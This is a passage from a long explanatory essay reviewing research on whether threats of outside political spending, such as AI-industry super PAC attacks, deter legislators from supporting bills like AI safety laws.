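Dan Boren, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, voted against the Employee Free Choice Act, a bill that labor unions badly wanted. He said he then got a message that the unions would "come in big" against him if his primary opponent had a real chance. The opponent did not, and the unions stayed out. When he told this story, Boren mentioned Blanche Lincoln, a Democratic senator whom the unions were spending against at the time. Her race helped make the threat believable to him, though it came too late to affect his vote. His case also shows that a group needs a plausible challenger to support,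 so legislators without one have less to fear.

The employee's remark fits the reputation models, in which an attack can deter others even if its target survives. But people who work for such groups have an incentive to believe that their losses are useful. Hall is also an imperfect example, because he had just been through a hard primary himself, and large-scale deterrence requires the same reaction from legislators who have only watched one.

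### How far to trust the interviews

Only about one in nine of the people Tokaji and Strause approached agreed to talk. People who are angry about outside money may be more willing to discuss it, which would make the problem look worse than it is. But the members who fear it most may be the least willing, which would make the problem look smaller. Tokaji and Strause also began with the races that attracted the most outside money, so they heard mainly from people who had experienced such spending, and much less from legislators in districts with little of it.

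The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political spending, published a critique the day the study came out. In *“New Soft Money,” Same Old Arguments*, Blackburn (2014) points out that 14 of the 15 people who spoke on the record were defeated candidates or retired members. Nine had lost in 2012, and losing candidates have a reason to blame outside spending. Blackburn also says, without giving evidence, that the retired members stepped down to avoid difficult races. However, former members who don't plan to run again can describe their fears to an interviewer without inviting an attack.

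A more serious problem is that the former members mostly talked about other members. Boren was sure that millions of dollars of spending influenced members' decisions, but said "it never did with me". Walsh said some members considered their scores when they voted, while his own were high "just because that's who I was". Critz thought fear affected some of his colleagues' decisions and that "no one would ever admit" it. If Critz is right, a denial is very weak evidence that a member wasn't influenced. But his view also makes it hard to disprove that fear affects decisions, because both an admission and a denial would fit that claim.

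The agreement across parties is more reassuring. Walsh strongly opposed campaign finance rules and said he would have "got just killed without outside money", yet he described the fear of challengers much as the Democrats did. In *Fact Finding on the New Soft Money*, Tokaji (2014) calls this agreement perhaps the study's most surprising finding. He and Strause were not neutral either. The Open Society Foundations, founded by the liberal donor George Soros, paid for the study, and in 2016 the two wrote that they favor reasonable limits on campaign contributions and spending.

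The interviews are good evidence that politicians think about outside spending and believe it influences their colleagues, but not of how many votes it changes.

### Threat or accountability?

Blackburn also objects to the word "threat". He imagines a senator from West Virginia who votes for a tax subsidy for a coal mine. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, might then run ads telling her constituents how she voted, and she might lose support. Blackburn calls this normal politics, in which voters learn what their senator did, and argues that only a politician who would rather they didn't know could see it as a threat.

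Tokaji and Strause anticipated much of this. They have little sympathy for incumbents who complain that they might be voted out, since democracy depends on that possibility. They also accept that ads criticizing a vote can inform the public and keep legislators in line with their constituents. But they worry that legislators will instead follow the wishes of the people paying for the ads. They leave open whether the threats do more harm than good.

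Blackburn's argument is about whether deterrence is bad and does not show that it is rare. The senator in his example would presumably think about the Sierra Club before she voted. Blackburn also assumes that the ads tell voters about the vote, so his argument does not cover attack ads on other subjects, such as those Bores's supporter described.

### Surveys of state legislators

Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, in *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), used surveys to study a related fear. They wanted to know why legislators vote against bills that would give them part of what they want. In 2014 they emailed every state legislator, and 257 (5%) replied. They asked the legislators what gas tax they would prefer, then offered a bill that moved the existing tax halfway there. According to Northwestern IPR's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?*, 23% said they would vote no.

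Refusals on this scale can defeat a popular bill. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber would gain from a bill but a fifth of them reject it, it gets 48 votes and fails.

In 2017 the three researchers surveyed 215 legislators from 44 states at a conference in Boston, asking who would punish them for supporting a compromise. Good Authority's *Biden wants to bring Democrats and Republicans together*, which the researchers wrote themselves, gives the results:

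| Group | Legislators who thought it somewhat or very likely to punish them |
|---|---|
| Voters in their own party's primary | 58% |
| Campaign donors | 40% |
| General election voters | About 25% |

The survey did not ask about super PACs, so this result may not mean that legislators fear voters more than money. A donor can punish a legislator by no longer giving to her, while a super PAC tries to turn primary voters against her. A legislator who fears an expensive primary attack could therefore reasonably have named primary voters as the danger.

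The fear seems to affect how legislators vote. Anderson and colleagues found that state legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish compromise were 21 percent less likely to support a given proposal. These legislators might also have had angrier constituents, or have used voters as an excuse. Anderson and colleagues also found that House Republicans were more likely to vote against compromise bills between 2011 and 2015 if their districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that often threatened primary challenges. Another possible explanation for the Plan B revolt, then, is that members feared their own voters and learned from the scorecards what those voters would hear.

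In survey experiments, Anderson and colleagues found that most primary voters reward compromise, despite legislators' fears. Only those who opposed the particular deal, about a third of a legislator's primary voters, punished her for it. Legislators seem to have paid more attention to this minority than to the larger number who approved. A threat of outside spending could skew their attention in the same way, because a legislator can easily imagine the attack ad and may forget the voters who would like her AI bill.

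Actual votes suggest a much weaker effect. *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?* (Fowler and Fu, 2026) analyzes about 8 million votes by individual members of Congress from 1995 to 2022. States hold their primaries on different dates, mostly between March and September, so Fowler and Fu compared members who had just got through their primary with members of the same party, voting on the same bills, who had not. Members voted only slightly less ideologically after their primary. If they always voted as they did just after winning a primary, the gap between the parties would shrink by about 1%.

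Only about four House members lose a primary in an average election year, so most members could reasonably worry little about losing. But so few may also lose because the rest are always careful. A member who has won this year's primary still has to think about the next one, and Fowler and Fu acknowledge that they cannot measure what would happen if the danger disappeared. Their data also leave out bills that nobody dared to write.

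### Elon Musk and the Senate Republicans

Tokaji and Strause found no sitting member who would speak on the record, but a few have done so since Elon Musk made the threat openly. Musk spent at least $288 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. In response to a later report that he might fund challengers to Republicans who opposed Trump's nominees, he wrote, "How else? There is no other way" (Fortune, 2024). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, said Musk and his colleague Vivek Ramaswamy had talked about keeping "a naughty list and a nice list" of members based on their votes.

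Some Republican senators told reporters that threats of outside spending were working. The Hill's *GOP senators terrified of crossing Trump, facing Musk-funded challengers* quotes an anonymous senator who said Trump had intervened in primaries before, "but money does count". Talking Points Memo's *Cowed Republican Senators Now Worried About Primary Challenges* quotes another senator, who said the threat was one reason why Bill Cassidy and Thom Tillis, both close to an election, had voted for certain nominees. This is one politician's explanation of other politicians' votes, but it is more useful than a general remark about fear because researchers could test it by checking whether senators who were years away from an election were more likely to vote no.

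In March 2025 Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, said her colleagues were "zip-lipped". She told reporters that her colleagues feared being "taken down" and "primaried", and feared what the media would call them, Good Morning America reported. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, replied that he did not know "a single Republican senator who feels that way", according to Must Read Alaska's *Umbrage taken*.

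Murkowski thought money was only one of the things her colleagues feared. On PBS, the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg suggested that another of her remarks about fear was closer to a concern about physical intimidation. Musk was also acting with a president whom most Republican primary voters admired, and the AI networks can't count on such help in every race.

Murkowski has less reason than most senators to fear a primary. In Alaska, candidates from every party run in a single primary, and the top four advance to the general election. Northwestern IPR's *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?* describes research by Harbridge-Yong which found that this system helped Murkowski in 2022 against a Trump-endorsed Republican. If fear of primaries keeps her colleagues silent, one would expect a senator in her position to speak up. But she was independent long before Alaska changed its rules. In 2010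 she lost the Republican primary and kept her seat as a write-in candidate.

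## Experiments on politicians and voters

Interviews cannot settle why Murkowski speaks more freely than her colleagues, but an experiment can avoid this kind of problem. If researchers choose at random which legislators to warn about a danger, the warned and unwarned groups should start out about equally brave, honest and safe in their seats. Any later difference between the groups then probably comes from the warning, or from chance.

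Researchers can hardly threaten legislators with a $10 million attack, so the experiments below warned legislators about a smaller danger, or measured how many votes attack ads move and whether voters care who paid for the ads. None of the experiments concerned AI.

### A warning by mail

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested a warning on 1,169 state legislators before the November 2012 election. They chose nine states where PolitiFact, which rates the accuracy of politicians' statements, had a local affiliate, and randomly divided the legislators into three groups of about 390.

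They sent the first group three letters between August and October. Each letter reminded the legislator that PolitiFact was active in her state, described how a bad rating could damage her reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". They told the second group only that they were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to test whether being watched was enough to make legislators more careful. They did not contact the third group. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

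| Outcome, August 24 to November 6 | Warned | Not warned | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a claim "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| An article or blog post questioned a claim | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The p-value of 0.028 is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large, in the direction Nyhan and Reifler predicted, if the letters had no effect. At face value, the result means the letters cut public criticism of legislators' accuracy by about 55%. But it depends on very few legislators. About 11 of the warned legislators would have faced criticism at the unwarned groups' rate, and 5 did. When Nyhan and Reifler used a test designed for small counts, the one-sided p-value rose to just under 0.07. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the letters backfired, would double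 the original p-value to about 0.056. The experiment is decent evidence that a warning can change what politicians do, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The warned legislators were about as publicly active as the others, appearing in the news about as often and having about as much on their websites. They may have made fewer specific factual claims, but Nyhan and Reifler did not measure this. Similarly, a legislator might respond to a spending threat by writing a vaguer AI bill, which would be just as hard to detect.

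The letters only made legislators think about the risk of a bad rating. They did not increase that risk, since PolitiFact was already working in all nine states. The actual values of q and d therefore stayed the same, while legislators' estimates of them probably rose. A single well-publicized attack would have the same effect on legislators whom the group has no plans to attack. Nyhan and Reifler expected state legislators to be more sensitive than members of Congress because they get less news coverage, so one bad story makes up more of it, and because they have less money for advertising to counter it. Both reasons also apply to super PAC attacks.

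However, it is hard to infer the effect of spending threats from the effect of warnings about fact-checkers. A politician can easily avoid a bad rating by checking a claim or leaving it out, but to avoid an attack over AI, she has to give up a bill she may care about. That suggests spending threats should work less well than the letters did. But millions of dollars of hostile advertising is also a far worse punishment than a bad rating, which suggests they should work better.

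The letters may also have worked by reminding legislators that they ought to tell the truth, and the experiment can't separate this effect from fear. A super PAC can't appeal to conscience in the same way, and some legislators may defy it out of pride. Even these mild warnings seem to have annoyed legislators. Nyhan and Reifler enclosed a postcard for them to sign and return, and 21% of those who got the warning did so, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral letter.

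### Misjudging the voters

A legislator who fears an attack also has to guess how her voters will react to it, and politicians are often bad at this. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports surveys that asked 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. The pattern held across districts and states, although Republicans accounted for much of it.

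If legislators make the same mistake about AI, some will assume their voters are more hostile to regulation than they are, and so overestimate how much an attack would hurt.

But politicians may not always err in this direction. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a researcher described later work which found that political elites tend to assume the public agrees with them, whatever they believe. The interviewer, Matt Grossmann, noted that this work gave less support to the idea of a general conservative bias. If elites do assume agreement, a legislator who thinks AI needs regulating would tend to think her voters want it too, and would underestimate the danger of supporting it. The legislators most likely to overestimate the danger would be those who already doubted the bill, and they are easier to deter anyway because B is small for them.

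### How many votes an attack moves

Research on general elections gives legislators little reason to worry about advertising. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments and similar studies in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others by mail, telephone, doorstep visits or advertising. In the last two months before a general election, contact moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts. They then ran nine new experiments with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers door to door, and found an average effect of zero.

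Kalla and Broockman's evidence counts against the idea that ads work but each side's ads cancel out the other's. An opposing campaign does not know which voters the researchers randomly chose to contact, so it cannot aim its reply at them alone. If the contact had been effective on its own, the researchers would have found a difference between the voters who were contacted and those who were not.

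Campaigns had a larger effect when they reached voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately. The average effect was then 2.1 points, though the interval just included zero. These early effects faded. In one experiment, television ads moved voters by 5.4 points at first, but by roughly zero when researchers measured again later. A super PAC that starts attacking a candidate many months before the election may therefore get headlines and temporarily lower the candidate's polling without taking away many votes on election day.

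Few of these experiments tested television, where much of the money goes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested television ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed real campaign ads to some members of a representative sample of Americans, while others watched an ad for car insurance. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people. An ad moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

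Coppock and colleagues also looked for conditions in which ads did much better than this, and found none. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as well as those from candidates. Ads during the primaries were, if anything, slightly weaker than ads during the general election. This is only weak evidence against the idea that money matters most in primaries, because the participants came from the whole public, not only from primary voters, and the survey asked how they would vote in November, not in the primary. Most people also already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

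Online ads have been no more effective. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which Florida ZIP codes would get Facebook and Instagram ads from a Democratic-leaning political action committee in 2018. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but the effect on the Democratic vote was very small.

### Races where voters know little

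Ads have more effect on voters who know less about the candidates. Television markets provide a way to measure this, because two neighboring counties in the same state can lie in different markets and so receive different numbers of ads. Comparing such neighbors in elections from 2000 to 2018 gives an estimate of what one side gains by airing 100 more ads than the other in the last two months:

| Office | Gain in vote share from a lead of 100 airings |
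|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

The figures for the three lower offices also draw on a comparison of all counties, not only neighboring ones. The most likely reason for the pattern is that voters have fewer existing opinions about candidates for lower offices, so an ad has more influence. In surveys, nearly half of respondents could not place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, and House ads reduced the share of "don't know" answers about 16 times as much as presidential ads did. The effects are still modest. In House races, going from an unusually large disadvantage in advertising to an unusually large advantage gained a candidate about 0.9 points.

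All these races were general elections, where Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns fail to persuade anyone mainly because of party labels. A Democrat who learns something bad about the Democratic candidate will usually vote for her anyway, because the alternative is a Republican. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

Kalla and Broockman found only seven direct estimates for primaries, which averaged 4.5 points (interval −1.4 to 10.4). That interval includes zero, and the estimates range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 for a visit from the candidate, although Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clear. None of the seven was for television. The most precise estimate, for mail, was 1.4 points. It is probably a better guide than the average to what a super PAC can do, since a super PAC can't send the candidate to voters' doors. Ballot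 measures, which also come without party labels, offer firmer support for the explanation, with an average effect of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0).

The decision rule requires the chance of losing the seat, which can be very different from the share of the vote. Suppose two candidates compete and a legislator's final vote share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the table, a loss of 1 point is about the most that advertising seems to cause in a House general election, and a loss of 4.5 points is the average from the primary experiments. The other numbers are illustrative.

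| Expected vote share | Chance of winning if nobody attacks | If an attack takes 1 point | If an attack takes 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| 60% | 98% | 96% | 86% |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a legislator who backs an AI bill has a 6% risk of being attacked. If she is in a tied primary and would lose 4.5 points if attacked, backing the bill would have to be worth at least 1.9% of what her seat is worth to her. For a safe legislator who would lose 1 point, the threshold is only 0.08%. Most incumbents are closer to the second case, unless the money attracts a strong challenger.

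Legislators may not reason this way, though, because few people in politics rely on experiments. A New Republic article on whether political ads work points out that no candidate will willingly stop advertising to create a control group, and that much of the accepted wisdom about campaigns comes from hunches and habit. A legislator whose consultants believe that television ads win elections will fear ads from the other side, whatever the experiments show.

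### Who paid for the ad

Voters tend to punish a candidate who attacks a rival. An outside group can make the attack for her, and voters can't punish the group because it isn't on the ballot. For *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky ran three experiments in which they showed people the same negative ad and changed only its sponsor. They found that candidates benefit when a party makes the attack, and even more when an independent group does. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, participants thought worst of the candidate when they believed she had sponsored the ad and best of her when they believed an outside group had.

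The argument that AI money will cause a backlash depends on voters disliking the sponsor, so it matters how they react to learning who the donors are. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) tested this with 2,020 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about an invented state senate race between an incumbent, Mike Erickson, and a challenger, James Cook. They rated both men, then watched a professionally made ad that accused Erickson of raising his own pay and rewarding companies that sent jobs overseas.

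Some participants saw no information about who had paid for the ad. Others learned that it came from Cook himself or from a group called USA Forward. Some of those who saw the group's name also read that it does not disclose its donors. Others saw a list of its top donors, including a man who had given $3 million and a technology company that had given $1.1 million.

Every version of the ad hurt Erickson. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. His rating fell least when Cook sponsored the ad. Naming the group's big donors also seemed to reduce the damage, and Erickson won about as many votes in that version as when Cook was the sponsor. But he did significantly better than in only one other version, the one in which the group admitted to hiding its donors. His rating did not differ significantly from that in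 the version with no sponsor. Admitting that its donors were secret did not hurt the group, perhaps because viewers did not notice the admission or think about what it meant.

Dowling and colleagues note that two earlier experiments, both involving members of the same team, also found that information about top donors makes a group's attack less effective. These experiments add a little support for the finding beyond this one sample. Disclosure does not seem to hurt groups with a few rich donors more than groups with many small ones, which counts against the view that voters are reacting mainly to billionaires.

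The drop of over one point in Erickson's rating is more than 20 times the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found for presidential ads. Part of the difference is probably real, since participants had never heard of Erickson and learned most of what they knew about him from the ad. An obscure state legislator is in a similar position. But part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because participants rated Erickson just before and just after watching one hostile ad, with no reply from him, no news coverage and no time to forget it.

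These results give legislators little reason to expect an attack to help them. Disclosure made d smaller but not negative, and Erickson lost support in every version. However, the experiments leave out most of the ways a real attack could backfire. Nobody could donate to Erickson, no rival group could spend money defending him, and no newspaper could make him famous. The donors were also fictional, so participants had no earlier opinion of them. Voters who already distrust a particular AI company or investor might react more strongly if they saw its name, but a committee name such as Think Big doesn't reveal who is behind it.

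Attack ads can also benefit a third candidate who is neither the attacker nor the target. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari found this effect in a large field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and a survey experiment about an invented one (*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*). In a crowded primary, this is a serious risk for a group that wants to replace a legislator, because the third candidate may hold the same views as the target.

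### From opinion to votes

Even if the public dislikes Leading the Future's position on AI, as a Bores supporter says on the Effective Altruism Forum, that protects a legislator only if people vote on the issue.

Suppose that 70 of 100 primary voters want the government to regulate AI and 30 do not, and that a candidate's position on AI would change the votes of one of the 70 and four of the 30. A candidate who sponsors an AI safety law then gains one vote and loses four, although a large majority agrees with her. A poll on whether people favor regulation would show the 70% support but not the lost votes. To measure those, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other issues, such as housing or health care, preferably with the AI positions assigned at random. These numbers are invented, and it could just as easily be that more of the 70 would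 switch.

Campaigns often use message tests, in which a pollster shows an argument to some respondents and compares their answers with everyone else's. These small experiments have the same weakness as Erickson's race. They measure how people react to an argument they have just heard, often without a reply, and the early persuasion in Kalla and Broockman's data had faded by election day. Whoever pays for the test also chooses which arguments to try, so a good result for one side's best message against the other side's worst is weak evidence.

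Kalla and Broockman did find one situation in which telling general-election voters about a candidate's position works. The candidate has to hold an unusually unpopular view, and the opposing campaign has to invest heavily in finding the voters who would mind. In one such case, a campaign surveyed voters individually to find those it could persuade, and its mail moved them by 3.9 points. The method reaches only some voters because most don't answer such surveys. Supporters of AI regulation could try it against a legislator who votes for federal preemption.

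## Statistical studies of outside money and legislators' votes

None of these experiments recorded a vote in a legislature. Researchers usually study whether money changes those votes by matching campaign finance reports with roll calls. They often find that legislators who get more money from an industry are more likely to vote in its favor, but this pattern can have several causes.

### Why the correlation is hard to read

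Groups tend to fund politicians who already agree with them. If an investor gives money to 50 legislators who have always opposed AI regulation, the money will correlate with their votes even if it changed none of them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which uses contributions as a proxy for contact with lobbyists, found that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from more conservative districts. It estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on legislators' votes.

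Outside groups can also spend after a vote to reward it, and they spend far more in some races than in others. Rocca found in *Allocating Unlimited Money* that whether super PACs spent in a House race between 2012 and 2018 depended strongly on the electoral context, even after controlling for the incumbent's influence in Congress. A divided district may therefore both attract outside money and lead its member to vote cautiously, even if the money didn't affect the vote.

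Successful threats make the problem worse because they leave no spending to count. In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) add up many kinds of corporate political activity but warn that their total excludes such threats.

Such threats can even make money look less influential than it is. Suppose an industry gives money to 10 of 100 legislators, all 10 vote its way, and the other 90 vote against it. The two groups' support for the industry differs by 100 percentage points. If 40 of the 90 then give in to an implicit threat, the industry gains 40 votes, but the difference shrinks to about 56 points.

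### Studies of direct contributions

Most of the older research covers PAC contributions to candidates. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on these contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Some studies found very large effects. One estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry made a vote for sugar subsidies almost certain, and that without its contributions the industry would have lost a 1985 vote 203 to 210 instead of winning it 267 to 146.

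Ansolabehere and colleagues then ran their own test with data from 1978 to 1994, using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that rates House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote with it. After controlling for each member's party and the voting patterns of the member's district, they found that an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher. An extra $50,000 from labor PACs was associated with a score about 6 points lower. By comparison, replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.

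They also used legislator fixed effects, which compare each member only with herself at other times. This removes the effect of any belief she held throughout the period. The effects of both kinds of money then became tiny and statistically insignificant. Members who began getting more business money did not vote with business more often than before.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary contributions buy many votes, but much weaker evidence against deterrence. If a member fears the same group throughout her career, a fixed effect for that member removes the influence of that fear from the estimate, along with the influence of her beliefs. Because PAC contributions are legally capped, the data also contain nothing like an $8 million attack.

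Averages over many votes may also hide an effect on the few that matter most. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (2019) examined two decades of House votes, on the theory that groups would buy just enough votes to pass a bill. It found that narrow passage was linked to well-timed contributions, and concluded that moneyed interests have remarkably effective control over contested bills. A group that wants to stop AI laws might similarly need to influence only a few members of a closely divided committee.

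### Independent expenditures and House votes

Balles, Matter and Stutzer's *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups?* studies independent expenditures, the kind of spending that super PACs do. It combines data on these expenditures and on contributions with House votes from 2005 to 2018 on more than 1,100 bills, and with records of which interest groups supported or opposed each bill. Independent expenditures were associated with how members voted, even with controls for constituents' preferences and fixed effects for each legislator.

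This result bears more directly on deterrence than the older ones, but it has two problems. A fixed effect controls for a member's general tendencies, but not necessarily for her sympathy for one industry. A member who has always liked coal companies, for example, may vote with them on coal bills and get their help at election time. The title also describes the spending as campaign support, and members' hope of support could produce the association as easily as their fear of an attack.

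Balles and colleagues expected local news coverage to weaken the link. They tested this by measuring how closely media markets match congressional districts, since local media have more reason to report on a member when most of their audience lives in her district. They found little evidence that it did.

*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2023), an earlier study by the same team, did find that attention matters. Across 647 House votes, members were more likely to vote against their constituents' position when they had received more money from groups that opposed that position. The effect was significantly larger when natural disasters or mass shootings distracted the public from politics. The two results are compatible, because even good local media can be busy covering a disaster on the day of a vote.

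In the earlier study, Balles and colleagues also found that retiring members did not respond more strongly to money after such events. This is what we would expect if re-election explains the pattern, since retiring members need neither votes nor campaign money. But retirement removes both the hope of campaign help and the fear of attack, so this comparison cannot separate the two motives.

### House Democrats and cryptocurrency

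The AI networks copied their strategy from the crypto industry, so votes on crypto bills could show whether it deters legislators. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how 212 House Democrats voted in 2025 on the GENIUS Act, which regulates a type of cryptocurrency called stablecoins, and the Clarity Act, which covers other crypto issues. Its model predicts each vote from the member's ideology, the share of households in her district with incomes over $200,000, the share of the district's residents who are Hispanic, and the money she received from crypto interests since the 2022 election cycle.

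| Difference between two members | Odds of voting for GENIUS | Odds of voting for Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 more in crypto money | 0.2% higher (p = 0.008) | 0.1% higher (p = 0.051) |
| One percentage point more households over $200,000 | 6.6% higher | 7.4% higher |
| One percentage point more Hispanic residents | 2.8% higher | 3.0% higher |

More conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes. A member's age, her margin of victory and the gap between Trump's and Kamala Harris's votes in her district did not matter.

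Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the model of the GENIUS Act vote, an extra $100,000 from the industry multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 1.22, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. An extra $500,000 would raise it to about 73%. But 55% of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, and $10,000 would raise a 50% chance only to about 50.5%. If the model is right, the money could have had a large effect on a few members and almost none on most.

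Ferguson and colleagues subtracted spending against a member from the member's total, which is a reasonable way to measure the industry's help but not fear of its attacks. If a $300,000 attack frightened a member into voting yes, the data would show a yes vote from someone with minus $300,000, making money look less effective. A member whom the industry neither helped nor attacked has a total of zero, even if she voted yes because she had seen it attack a colleague. A member who lost her seat to an attack in 2024 is not in the data, because she was no longer in the House to vote.

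The industry could also have given more to members it already expected to agree with it. Controlling for ideology only partly addresses this, because two equally conservative Democrats can have different views on crypto. Some of the money may even have been given after the votes, since the count runs to the end of July 2025 and President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18.

The finding about margins of victory is only weak evidence against deterrence. A member who barely won has more to fear, but a general election margin is a poor measure of the risk of losing a primary. The model also has no term that would allow money to matter more in close seats.

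*How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2020), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, used a stronger design. It followed House members who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 to see which of them later voted to weaken the law. Each additional $100,000 in contributions was associated with 13.9% higher odds of doing so. All of these members had supported the same law, so a difference in their original votes can't explain the result. But banks could have given some members money because they noticed those members were already changing their minds.

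### A natural experiment in the states

The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United* gave researchers something closer to an experiment. Before the ruling, 23 states banned corporations from making independent expenditures in state elections. The ruling ended all the bans at once, so researchers can compare changes in those states with changes elsewhere. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change in the 23 states is an effect of the ruling.

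The ruling brought in more money. *Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014) found that independent spending rose everywhere between 2006 and 2010, but more than twice as much in states that had lost a ban as in the others. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) found that, over a longer period, it rose 127% in states that had lost a ban and 48% in the others.

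Some of the clearest effects of *Citizens United* are on who wins elections. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. Gilens and colleagues cite two other studies that found Republican gains. One of them, Harvey and Mattia (2019), also found that Republican legislators in the affected states became more conservative. These results are mainly evidence that the ruling changed who held office, so a shift in policy after it does not prove that spending deterred legislators.

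### Antitakeover laws

*Citizens United, Independent Expenditures, and Agency Costs* (Werner and Coleman, 2015) comes closer to finding deterrence. It uses changes in state law from before *Citizens United* rather than the ruling itself. It examines laws that make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes. These laws protect managers' jobs, often at shareholders' expense, so managers have a reason to spend company money to get them.

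*Corporate managers protect themselves at shareholders expense with campaign spending* (Werner, 2015) covers 38 states over 15 years, during which seven banned corporate independent expenditures. Allowing this spending was associated with one additional antitakeover law out of a possible five, and the average was 2.5. The effect appeared only when more than 22% of the seats in a state's lower house were competitive, meaning that the winner got less than 60% of the vote. Werner concludes that the pressure works only if legislators feel vulnerable.

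Deterrence should produce that pattern, but replacement could too, since money can change more winners where more races are close. To tell the two apart, Werner and Coleman would have needed to follow the votes of individual legislators who stayed in office. The seven states also adopted their bans after scandals or pressure from reform groups, and those events could themselves have made legislators less willing to do favors for corporate managers.

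Werner and Coleman had earlier found no effect of independent expenditures on minimum wages, inequality or how liberal state policy was. Werner's explanation is that business has the most influence on specialized subjects that the public cares less about. If so, outside money should have more effect on the technical details of an AI safety law, such as who must report an incident and how soon, than on whether the state regulates AI at all.

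### Taxes after *Citizens United*

Gilens and colleagues tested whether the ruling changed policy as well as election results. They compared each state that had lost a ban with a weighted average of the unaffected states, choosing the weights so that the two matched closely from 2000 to 2009. They then measured how far the two diverged between 2010 and 2016.

Corporate income tax rates fell by about 4% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.28 percentage points. In the eight states that had banned spending by corporations but not by unions, they fell by about 8%. Rules for civil lawsuits also became more favorable to companies. Laws on abortion, gun control and the government's power to take private property did not change significantly.

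This pattern makes it less likely that Republican gains explain the whole effect, because more Republicans should also have meant more conservative abortion and gun laws. However, the estimate for abortion did move in the conservative direction, though it is very uncertain. The money might also have helped elect more business-friendly members of both parties, which would also change policy by replacing legislators rather than deterring them. Gilens and colleagues mention fear of future attacks as a possible cause but do not test it.

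Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling and found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special tax breaks for individual companies. They compared the average change in 21 affected states with the average change in 27 unaffected states. They argue that this is more robust than building a comparison for each state, which involves subjective choices.

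The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10–20%, so a 4% cut would be too small for their method to detect. Together, the studies suggest that the ruling did not cause large tax cuts but may have caused small ones. Slattery and colleagues also note that the bans may have done little to limit corporate influence. If so, ending them would change little even if money has a large effect on policy.

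### Evidence from Congress

No such comparison is possible for Congress, because the same federal rules apply to every race. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) instead compared members' votes with surveys of their constituents on the same bills. After *Citizens United*, members voted 2.1 percentage points more often with people in the top three of 12 income groups and 4.2 points less often with people in the bottom three. This happened in both parties, so Republican gains alone do not explain it.

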